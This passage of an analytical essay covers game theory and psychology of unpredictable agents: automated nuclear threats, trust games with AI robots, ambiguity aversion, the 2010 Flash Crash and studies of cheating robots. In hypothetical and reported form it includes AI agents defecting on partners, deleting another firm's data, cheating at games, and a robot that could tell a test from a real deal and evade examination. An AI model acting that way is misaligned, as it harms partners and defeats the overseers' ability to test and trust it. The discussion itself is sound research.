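A leader can also make a threat credible by giving up control of it. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Leaders could go further and let a computer decide. In theory, this would make the response to a violation easier to predict, although people may also worry about the computer making a mistake.

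Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people would respond to such a system. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Every participant first read an ambiguous warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit nuclear threat, in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically. In the scenario, Western intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real, because an automatic threat is of little use if the other side doubts that the system is switched on.

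Among 800 British citizens surveyed in September 2023, explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous warning. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35 per cent after the ambiguous warning. Support for crossing the line was 45 per cent after an explicit threat and 54 per cent after the ambiguous warning. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. With a computer in control, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent with Putin in control.

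The wording may explain some of this, because the automated version included an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second survey of about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

They then surveyed 117 British members of Parliament, using the milder wording and showing each of them both nuclear threats. The MPs gave these average estimates of the risk:

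| Threat | Nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Accidental use even if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | not asked | |
| Explicit, Putin decides | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

The last column shows how much NATO could expect to reduce the risk by respecting the line. By the MPs' estimates, this reduction was no larger with automation, so under the condition for yielding they had no more reason to give in. Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. In the first public survey, too, automation raised the perceived risk of an accident by over 13 points, about as much as it raised the perceived risk from crossing the line.

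Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the side making the threat, because the target will perceive more danger. That is doubtful if the danger remains after the target has complied. They also offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome, which would be close to maximin. Or they may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented weapon. The survey results fit both explanations, and stating a preference about an imaginary crisis is very different from making the decision in a real one.

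In the public surveys, explicit threats also worked against Russia by making people see it as more threatening and increasing support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. The side that makes the threat might win the immediate dispute but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

If an agent always yields, others who know this have no reason to yield to it. Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applies this to self-driving cars. If a pedestrian knows that a car will always stop, stepping into the road is safe, and the car may move slowly through a busy street. A human driver might be distracted or aggressive, so the pedestrian has a reason to wait. Charles Fox and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model the encounter as a version of the game of chicken,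 in which a small risk of collision makes the pedestrian cautious again. Both arguments come from models, so they don't establish how people behave around real self-driving cars.

Even a tiny risk can make a pedestrian yield, because a collision is so much worse than a delay. If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting a few seconds, the pedestrian is better off waiting whenever the car fails to stop more than once in 100,000 times. The condition for yielding holds because waiting on the pavement removes nearly all of the risk. It would not hold if the car sometimes swerved onto the pavement, however frightening the car was.

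Deliberately programming cars to hit people occasionally would still be a terrible idea, even if the threat worked and collisions were rare. Suppose cars fail to stop slightly more than once in 100,000 times and meet a million pedestrians a year. If everyone stepped out, the cars would hit about ten people a year. If 99 per cent waited, they would hit about one every ten years, but the victims would be among those who step out regardless, such as small children and people who haven't seen the car. A modest fine for stepping out could also make everyone else wait. If the fine reduced a pedestrian's payoff by 4 and the chance of having to pay it were one in three, stepping out would reduce the payoff by 1.33 on average. That is more than a pedestrian loses by waiting, so the car could go on stopping every time.

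## When others limit their dealings or walk away

Unlike the two drivers in a game of chicken, many agents can stop dealing with a counterpart they find hard to predict. If B's agent deletes one of A's tables on a server they share, A's agent can move its records elsewhere, but it then loses the benefits of sharing. How reliable B's agent has to be for A to stay depends on the stakes. A may gain from studying B's agent before deciding, depending on why that agent is unpredictable.

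### How reliable a partner has to be

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a business deal. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. Bob acts through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. If the robot cooperates, Alice gets her money back and half the profit. If it defects, it keeps her money. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

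| Trust game | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns Alice an average of

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100.

This is above zero only if p is greater than 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. A robot that defects in one deal out of six wipes out everything Alice earns in the other five. In general, if Alice gains G when the robot cooperates and loses L when it defects, she comes out ahead on average only if it cooperates with a probability above L/(G + L). Suppose A saves 1 a week by sharing the server and loses 50 if B's agent deletes a table. Sharing then benefits A on average only if B's agent leaves A's tables alone in more than 98 per cent of weeks.

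The threshold is the same whether the robot defects by mistake, on purpose or at random. But the cause matters when Alice can study the robot before she decides. Suppose first that robots defect only because some are badly built. Half of them cooperate 95 per cent of the time and half only 60 per cent, and Alice can't tell which kind Bob has. On average they cooperate 77.5 per cent of the time, so she walks out because trusting the robot would lose her 7 on average. If she can pay 2 to learn how reliable this robot is, she will trust the good kind, which earns her 14, and avoid the bad kind. This earns her 7 on average, or 5 after paying for the study, so she does better by studying the robot than by walking out.

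The study can be simple. If Alice runs a copy of the robot 17 times and it cooperates every time, she can be fairly sure that it meets her threshold, because a robot that cooperated only 83.3 per cent of the time would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the robot can't tell a test from a real deal.

### When the partner chooses its own odds

Bob might instead design the robot to earn him as much as possible. In a single deal, he gets 100 by defecting against a trusting Alice and 20 by cooperating, so he would send a robot that always defects. Alice foresees this and walks away, and both earn nothing.

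Kovařík and colleagues ask whether Alice and Bob could do better if Alice could pay to examine the robot, a process they call simulation. In mixed-strategy simulation, she learns how likely the robot is to take each action, while in pure-strategy simulation she learns which action it will take this time. If a robot plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability one third, learning the probabilities doesn't help Alice, but learning each move in advance lets her win every round.

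Suppose that simulation costs 2 and reveals only the probabilities. Bob still might not send a trustworthy robot.

1. If Bob sends a robot that always cooperates, and Alice examines it and trusts it, she earns 18 after the cost and he earns 20.
2. Bob could send a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Alice would still trust it, and he would earn 20.8.
3. The same argument takes him down to 85 per cent, where trusting earns Alice 2 on average, just enough to cover the cost of the examination.
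4. He can go lower still. Once Alice has paid the 2 she can't get it back, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3 per cent of the time. A robot at exactly that level earns Bob 33.3.
5. At that level, trusting earns Alice nothing on average, and she has already spent 2. She foresees this and does not pay for the examination.
6. Without it she could only trust blindly, and Bob's best response to blind trust is a robot that always defects. Alice therefore walks out.

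Bob has no reason to send a more reliable robot even occasionally, because the 83.3 per cent robot earns him more both when Alice examines it and when she trusts it blindly. His freedom to set the odds therefore loses him the deal. He would be better off if he could commit to a robot that always cooperates, but nothing stops him from lowering its reliability slightly just before he sends it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the probabilities can't make both players better off whenever the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. Bob can have the robot treat her badly after every move except the one he wants her to make. He can then reduce what she earns from that move to the amount she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no gain left to pay for the simulation.

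Predicting the exact action works much better. Alice can now walk out whenever the robot is about to defect, so Bob can't hide a few defections among many acts of cooperation. But she won't examine every robot, because Bob would then always cooperate and her 2 would be wasted. With these payoffs, Alice ends up examining the robot in 80 per cent of deals and trusting it blindly in the rest, while Bob sends a defecting robot in 2 per cent. Bob then averages 20 whichever robot he sends, since a defecting one gets 100 a fifth of the time. Alice also does equally well either way, because blind trust saves her 2 but loses her an extra 100 in one deal out of fifty. She earns 17.6 on average.

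For today's AI agents, learning the probabilities is usually the more realistic case. Anyone who can run a copy of a language model can find out how often it cooperates, but the copy's random draws won't match the original's. Bob could help by fixing the robot's random numbers in advance and revealing them, if Alice could check that the robot would use them. He might also make the robot easier to examine or pay part of the cost. But Kovařík and colleagues point out that if Bob paid Alice to examine the robot, she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.

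Complete predictability can also prevent a deal. In another of their examples, Bob has to put his profits in an account protected by a password. If Alice can predict every random draw he makes, she can predict the password and steal the money, so he refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, a random password is safe. Bob's agent may therefore need to be predictable about whether it will cooperate but not about its passwords, and a tool that reveals everything would make both predictable.

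### Trusting in part

So far, Alice could only risk everything or nothing. Suppose she can also set up the deal in a place with higher taxes but safer banks, so that both sides gain less from cooperation and the robot can steal less. Similarly, on the shared server, A might give B's agent access only to its less important tables.

| Trust game with partial trust | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
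|---|---|---|
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Partial trust earns Alice 10p − 25(1 − p), so it is better than walking out if p is above 25/35, or 71.4 per cent. Full trust is better than partial trust if

20p − 100(1 − p) > 10p − 25(1 − p), which means p > 75/85 ≈ 88.2%.

(The paper gives 88.3 per cent.) The extra option lets Alice deal with robots she would otherwise have refused, but it also makes her stricter about full trust. If her only alternative were to refuse, she would fully trust a robot that cooperates 85 per cent of the time. With the extra option, she trusts it only partially.

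Alice's stricter standard preserves the deal when Bob chooses the odds. As before, he can lower the robot's reliability from 100 per cent without losing her trust. But if he goes below 88.2 per cent and she examines the robot, she will switch to partial trust, and his average payoff will fall from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2 per cent, where full trust still earns Alice 5.9, more than the examination costs.

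In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes examines the robot, then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she partially trusts it without examining it. With a simulation cost of 2, she examines the robot in about 31 per cent of deals, and Bob sends the defector in 8 per cent. The table compares the average payoffs, and its rows for partial trust and exact prediction are calculated from the payoffs above.

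| What Alice can learn | Her choices | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's probabilities | All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's probabilities | Partial trust as well | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| The robot's exact action | All or nothing | 17.6 | 20 |

A halfway option has this effect only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Here partial trust cuts the loss by three quarters and the gain by half. If it halved both, so that Alice gained 10 or lost 50, it would break even at 83.3 per cent, just like full trust. Alice would then never have a reason to prefer it to both full trust and walking out, so it would not stop Bob from lowering the robot's reliability all the way to 83.3 per cent.

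The robot must also be unable to tell whether Alice trusts it fully or partly. If it could tell, it might defect whenever she held something back, and the negative result for robots that see her move would apply again. So A might do better to hide from B's agent which of A's tables have backups, although A would have lost nothing by revealing this in the preemptive strike game.

On these payoffs, partial trust also supports a deal only if examining the robot to learn the probabilities lowers Alice's payoff by less than about 4.8. Exact prediction would still be worthwhile if it lowered her payoff by up to about 16.7. Even then, the good outcome isn't guaranteed. Kovařík and colleagues show that when Alice can learn only the probabilities, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. If Bob expects her to walk away and so doesn't build a reliable robot, she has no reason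 to examine it, and both get nothing.

### When nobody knows the odds

Alice can't use her thresholds if she can't put a number on p. People tend to dislike such situations. Ellsberg, who lectured on the political uses of madness, also devised the best-known example of this dislike. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you draw a ball of the winning colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences, because if the chance of drawing red from it is below one half, the chance of drawing black must be above one half. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

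Maximin is an extreme form of caution in which Alice chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −100 for full trust, −25 for partial trust and 0 for walking out, so she walks out. She would do the same even if the payoff from cooperation were a million.

In a milder version, Alice thinks p lies within a range and judges each option by its average payoff if p is at the bottom of that range. All the ranges in the table are centred on 85 per cent, so the robot looks equally reliable in every row, and only Alice's uncertainty grows from one row to the next.

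| What Alice knows about p | Full trust at worst | Partial trust at worst | Walking out | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 85% | 2 | 4.75 | 0 | Partial trust |
| 80% to 90% | −4 | 3 | 0 | Partial trust |
| 70% to 100% | −16 | −0.5 | 0 | Walk out |
| No idea | −100 | −25 | 0 | Walk out |

Not knowing the probabilities favours walking out, because its payoff is zero whatever the robot does. Each percentage point by which Alice extends the range downward lowers the worst case by 1.2 for full trust and 0.35 for partial trust. As she becomes less sure, she therefore gives up full trust first and partial trust later. Someone who went by the middle of the range would choose partial trust in all of the first three rows.

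This kind of caution can also stop Alice from learning. Suppose she could pay 2 for a study that would tell her p exactly. If p might be as low as 70 per cent, then in the worst case she learns that the robot is unreliable and walks out having lost 2. That is worse than walking out straight away, so if she looks only at the worst case, she won't pay, even though the robot might be excellent. Fudenberg and colleagues suspected something similar of the players who always defected in their experiment. Bob can get around this by paying for the study himself, or by proposing a first deal so small that Alice doesn't mind losing money on it.

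Ambiguity leads agents to withdraw only when they can do so safely. In the stag hunt, the maximin choice was to attack. If A's agent can't move its records off the server, the caution that would otherwise make it leave might make it lock B's agent out.

### What people expect of language models

In theory, then, people have a reason to avoid an AI agent whose behaviour they can't put odds on. But one experiment suggests that some people expect language models to be predictable. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students in Edinburgh play a guessing game called a beauty contest. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, which is shared if players tie.

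A player who expects the others to choose at random should guess about 33, which is two thirds of 50. If the others are likely to have thought of that too, about 22 is a better guess. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the equilibrium, but real players rarely go that far. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason many steps ahead. For example, Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

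The students first played against one another and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, and just over a third guessed higher, by 7 points. The share choosing zero rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices against the models. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four mentioned cooperation, expecting the models to choose zero so that everyone could share the prize. This is a strange idea of cooperation, since the players would share the prize equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was, and the total would be £3 in any case.

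The students overestimated these models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, which is a poor guess. But the mistake was harmless, because any number below 50 would have won. With guesses of 50, 50 and 0, for instance, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Students therefore had no reason to regret their mistake, even once they learned the results.

The evidence that people treat the models differently is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Everyone played against people first, so some students may have chosen lower numbers later because they had more time to think about the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked this by leaving out the one session in which students faced the three-player game against people at the start. The average difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant, and the increase in zeros was only marginally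 significant. They also report that the strongest reasoners were more likely to choose zero against the models, but that difference was also only marginally significant. They give the size of this group as 12 in one part of the paper and 17 in another.

The experiment did not measure how predictable the students found the models, so their guesses and a few written explanations are the only evidence of what they believed. The students also couldn't refuse to play, so the experiment can't show whether people walk away from AI agents. It does count against assuming that people find language models mysterious, because some students had a definite and flattering idea of how the models would behave.

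In Alice's position, however, the two flattering beliefs would lead to opposite choices. If she expects Bob's robot to cooperate, she should trust it. If she expects it to be rational and to care only about Bob's profit, she should walk out, because a rational robot defects in a single deal. Believing that an AI agent is clever therefore makes it easier to predict without making it safer to deal with. An experiment on withdrawal would need a game that participants can leave, and would vary what they know about the agent. Researchers could tell some participants that it had cooperated in 85 per cent of past deals, tell others that the figure was between 70 and 100 per cent, and tell the rest nothing. If more people left as the information became vaguer, ambiguity would be the cause.

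### The Flash Crash of 2010

Some automated trading systems withdrew from the US stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when events stopped making sense. Share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), which staff at the US futures and securities regulators based on trading records and interviews with trading firms.

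Traders were nervous that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time.

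High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. With few other buyers, they began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

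The selling program did not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as volume rose. At 9 per cent, those 27,000 contracts alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more, although the traders' holdings had grown by only 200. The program followed a simple fixed rule, and its owner could have predicted exactly how it would respond to any given volume. The high-frequency traders were also behaving as they usually did. The trouble came from the interaction between the program and the traders, much as the AI agents in the music experiment became hard to predict once they could see one another's choices.

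Unusual prices then drove other traders out. Many firms act as market makers, meaning they stand ready to buy from or sell to anyone. Their automated systems pause when prices move beyond set limits so that staff can investigate, and at about 2:45 many of them did. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading, and they told investigators what had worried them. The prices might have come from bad data. Exchanges might later cancel some of the trades, leaving a firm with shares it had not meant to own or owing shares it had not meant to sell. Because so many prices were falling at once, some also feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about and that their strategies "were not designed to handle".

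That last fear is close to ambiguity. These firms were used to calculating risks, but they had no record they could use to estimate the odds of an event they couldn't identify. Their responses resemble Alice's options. Some stayed but widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, which protects a dealer against surprises. Some offered to trade smaller amounts or went back to trading manually in only a few stocks. A significant number left the market completely.

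Sell orders kept arriving. Many came from ordinary investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell below a certain level, so each fall set off more selling. With the usual buyers gone, some orders could be filled only at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price because they have to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel them. Over 98 per cent of shares traded in the 20 minutes after 2:40 still sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, firms had checked their data and returned, and most prices were back to normal.

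Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they made things worse. Suppose, for example, that there are ten market makers, and staying in the market during the panic would cost each of them an expected 5. Each one that leaves makes prices more volatile, which costs each of the others 1, whether or not they have left too. A firm that leaves saves 5 and bears none of the harm it causes, so it should leave whatever the others do. But if all ten leave, each loses 9, compared with 5 if all ten stay, not counting the losses of investors who sold for a cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which withdrawing is the defection. In a real panic the effect may be stronger, because every departure also makes it riskier to stay.

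We can't know how far shares would have fallen on 6 May 2010 if the market makers had stayed, because we can't rerun the day. The explanation for why they left also rests on what firms said afterwards, and those that had left had an obvious interest in sounding prudent. But we can compare their withdrawal with a trading halt the same day. At 2:45:28 the exchange where the E-Mini trades automatically halted all trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. The market makers' own pauses in individual shares had removed buyers and left sellers in place, while the exchange's halt stopped both. The two markets differed in other ways, so the halt may not fully explain the recovery. The SEC had already drawn a similar conclusion, however, and after a preliminary report in May it announced automatic trading halts for every share in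 the S&P 500.

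## How people react to surprise and read intent into it

Some of the market makers that stopped trading on 6 May 2010 feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Game theory treats such a fear only as an estimate of risk. Because fear is also an emotion, frightened people may respond to an unpredictable agent differently than their best estimate would suggest.

Psychologists have tested three separate claims about how people react to surprise: that unpredictable harm is more stressful than predictable harm, that unexpected behaviour makes people see a mind behind it, and that people who see hostile intent retaliate more. They tested each claim on different people with different measures, so evidence for one doesn't support the others. A common account treats the three claims as one. If firm A's human manager finds that firm B's agent has deleted one of A's tables, this account predicts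 that the surprise will alarm the manager, who will then decide that the agent wanted the space and lock it out.

### Stress under unpredictable threat

In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 people played a guessing game. On each of 320 trials, they saw one of two rocks and predicted whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they received a painful electric shock to the hand, whatever they had predicted. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep learning.

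The researchers used each person's predictions to estimate how uncertain that person was at any moment, distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible uncertainty is the randomness that remains when someone knows the odds. Estimation uncertainty is about what the odds are, such as how often B's agent makes a mistake. Volatility uncertainty is about whether the odds are changing, as they might if B's owner moved the agent to a new model.

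Participants' reported stress followed irreducible uncertainty more closely than the other two kinds of uncertainty or recent surprises. If a shock has probability p, this uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. People were therefore most stressed when they thought a shock was as likely as not, after allowing for how many shocks they had just received. Their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. Their beliefs about the odds predicted their stress better than the true odds did.

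This kind of stress is a poor guide to strategy. In the stag hunt from the first section, the gain from attacking is 3q − 1, where q is the chance that the other agent attacks. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.7, but irreducible uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If A's manager acted on this stress alone, they would respond more strongly to a rival that attacked half the time than to one that attacked nine times out of ten.

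Participants in de Berker and colleagues' study had no opponent and no way to avoid a shock, so the study did not measure strategic choice. They took longest to decide when they were most uncertain, but they had nothing to gain from being quick. Those whose stress followed uncertainty more closely tended to make better predictions, which suggests that stress may sometimes help people learn about a threat.

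The NPU-threat test, which Schmitz and Grillon set out in a 2012 protocol, compares neutral, predictable and unpredictable conditions. *Differential effects of the translocator protein 18 kDa (TSPO) ligand etifoxine*, a drug study, used a version in which each condition lasted two minutes and a coloured shape appeared three times, for eight seconds each. The neutral condition had no shocks. In the predictable one, shocks came only while the shape was on the screen, and in the unpredictable one they could come at any time. Researchers typically measure how strongly people startle and how anxious they say they are.

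*Increased Anxiety After Stimulation of the Right Inferior Parietal Lobe* summarises earlier work in which a predictable shock causes brief fear, while the threat of an unpredictable one causes anxiety. *The relationship between dlPFC activity during unpredictable threat and CO2-induced panic symptoms* reports a test of 63 people in which both startle and anxiety ratings differed between three conditions. The differences also depended on whether a shape was on the screen.

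This test changes more than predictability, because with a warning signal people also know when they are safe. They can relax between shapes in the predictable condition, which they can't do in the unpredictable one. Some of the extra anxiety may therefore come from having to stay alert for longer. If B's agent could delete tables only during an announced hour each night, A's manager could likewise relax the rest of the time, even if nobody knew on which nights it would delete them.

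Cyril Herry and colleagues (2007) tested whether unpredictability has an effect when no harm can follow. They played neutral sound pulses to mice and people, at regular or irregular intervals. The irregular sounds kept the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, active for longer. They also made the mice behave more anxiously and drew people's attention towards emotional faces.

Other evidence makes it less clear that unpredictability alone is enough. *A high-resolution fMRI investigation of BNST and centromedial amygdala activity* used negative and neutral images and found no overall effect of predictability in the superficial part of the amygdala. Its stimuli and measurements both differed from those in the earlier work, so this is not a failed replication. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety*, a review, also raises the possibility that uncertainty has its effect only when the coming event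 may be bad. If so, an erratic agent that could do no damage would cause little stress.

### Seeing a mind in an unpredictable machine

People often talk to computers as if the machines had minds. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey in which 79 per cent of people said they scolded their computer when it failed to do what they wanted, and 73 per cent said they cursed it. Waytz and colleagues argue that people attribute humanlike minds to things partly because they want to understand and predict them. Everyone has long experience of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, so it is easy to explain a machine's odd behaviour the same way.

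In the first studies, students reported how often their computers went wrong. Those with more troublesome computers were more likely to say that their computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). Someone who knows little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be more inclined to see minds in them, so the researchers varied predictability directly in the next studies.

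In one study, 32 people read about robotic gadgets such as Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some read that they could program Clocky to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read only that Clocky would do one or the other. In another study, visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were unrelated to the questions, and it answered yes five times, eight times or twice, depending on the group. The table gives the average ratings of how much the machines seemed to have a mind, where 1 means "not at all".

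| Machine | Scale | Unpredictable | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets, rated at a computer | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Robot, compared with one that mostly answered yes | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| Robot, compared with one that mostly answered no | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.26 |

The unpredictable machine scored higher every time, but most of the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. In the museum, the difference between the random robot and the one that mostly answered yes was not statistically significant. The gadget studies also changed two things at once, because the owner of an unpredictable gadget had less control over it and less idea of what it would do.

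The brain scans showed more activity for unpredictable gadgets in a region that people use when thinking about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were not just speaking figuratively when they attributed minds to the gadgets. The scans don't prove this, because the same region is also active during other tasks, such as processing rewards and noticing wrong predictions. However, activity there was linked with activity in other areas involved in thinking about minds, which makes the interpretation more plausible.

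Wanting to predict a machine may be enough to make people see a mind in it, even if it does nothing unusual. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people the same videos of a robot, stopping each before the end. In one video a person hit the robot, which would then either strike back or pull away. Half of the participants had to predict what the robot would do next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They gave it an average mind rating of 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 from those who only watched. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of making predictions. But anyone choosing a best response to B's agent has a reason to predict it and stands to gain from being right.

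Seeing a mind in a machine also makes people feel that they understand it. In the last study, 42 people described two things as if they were human and two others objectively. The things included a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. People felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms, but Waytz and colleagues did not check whether their predictions were more accurate. If A's manager decides that B's agent deleted the table because it wanted more space, the agent's next move will seem easier to predict, even if the real cause was a mistyped name.

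Later work supports the link between trying to predict something's behaviour and attributing a mind to it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) lists four other studies in which people attributed more of a mind to a robot when they were trying to anticipate or explain its behaviour. *Mirages* (2023) extends the theory to chatbots and other dialogue systems, but does not test it with an experiment. It describes the process as mostly automatic, prompted by cues in the interface, and open to correction as people learn more. A language model's fluent sentences already provide many such cues, so unpredictability might add less to the impression of a mind than it does for an alarm clock.

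None of these studies measured whether participants thought the machine meant harm. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, but an alarm clock can seem to have a mind of its own without seeming malicious.

### Robots that cheat

Experiments in which a robot cheats come closer to the case of the deleted table, because the surprise leaves the participant worse off. Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, claimed to have won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that people rated the cheating robots as less fair and honest, and seemed more inclined to think the robots had mental states. People spoke more to a robot that cheated, and most to the one that changed its gesture.

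A false announcement could be a malfunction, whereas changing a gesture at the right moment looks like an attempt to win. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) examined this difference by having a robot change its gesture to win, lose or tie. Changing it to lose is just as odd as changing it to win, but people were more likely to treat the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. Surprise alone therefore can't explain the effect, and people also seem to respond to who gains and who loses.

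In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) tested whether other rude behaviour affects people as cheating does. Eighty people played 30 rounds of a hand-gesture game against a robot that an operator secretly controlled. The first two times the robot lost in the middle ten rounds, it cheated by changing its gesture to win, swore, insulted the participant or stretched its hand as a control, depending on the participant's group. On average, participants in the cheating group spoke 35 per cent of their words during those two rounds, compared with 15 per cent for insults, 10 per cent for swearing and 7 per cent for stretching.

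After the game, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires. With 20 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that cheating affected these descriptions differently from the other two kinds of rudeness. The swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating provoked a mixture of anger, confusion and surprise. The experiment also can't show whether people are especially sensitive to cheating, as Litoiu and colleagues believe, or tend to blame any loss on somebody. An experiment in which a robot harmed people without cheating would help to predict how A's manager would react if B's agent deleted a table without breaking any rule.

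People may read less intention into a machine's cheating than into a person's. Ullman and colleagues showed 179 people videos of either a human or a robot playing Battleship, a board game in which players hide ships on a grid. In one video, the player moved a ship to avoid a hit.

| Rating out of 7 | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
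| Intentional | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating raised the rating for intention by 0.79 for the human and 0.38 for the robot, though the difference was only marginally significant. Cheating also sharply reduced trust in both, by almost the same amount. The viewers had lost nothing, so they may have been more forgiving than a victim would be. Still, the ratings suggest that A's manager might stop trusting B's agent without concluding that it acted on purpose. The manager would then have a reason to limit the agent's access, but not necessarily to retaliate.

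### Hostile intent and retaliation

Some people are quicker than others to see ambiguous harm as deliberate. Psychologists call this tendency hostile attribution bias and have studied it mainly in children. In a typical test, a child hears a story in which another child knocks over their tower of blocks for no stated reason. The researcher asks whether it was an accident and what the listener would do next, and compares the answers with reports of how aggressive the listener is.

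*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef and colleagues, 2019) combined 111 studies with more than 29,000 participants. Children who saw more hostile intent in others were more aggressive on average, but the strength of the link varied widely between studies. It was stronger when the situation engaged children's emotions. An earlier meta-analysis by Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2002) put the average correlation at 0.17. If both traits follow a bell curve, this means that about 55 per cent of children who see more hostile intent than average are also more aggressive than average, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

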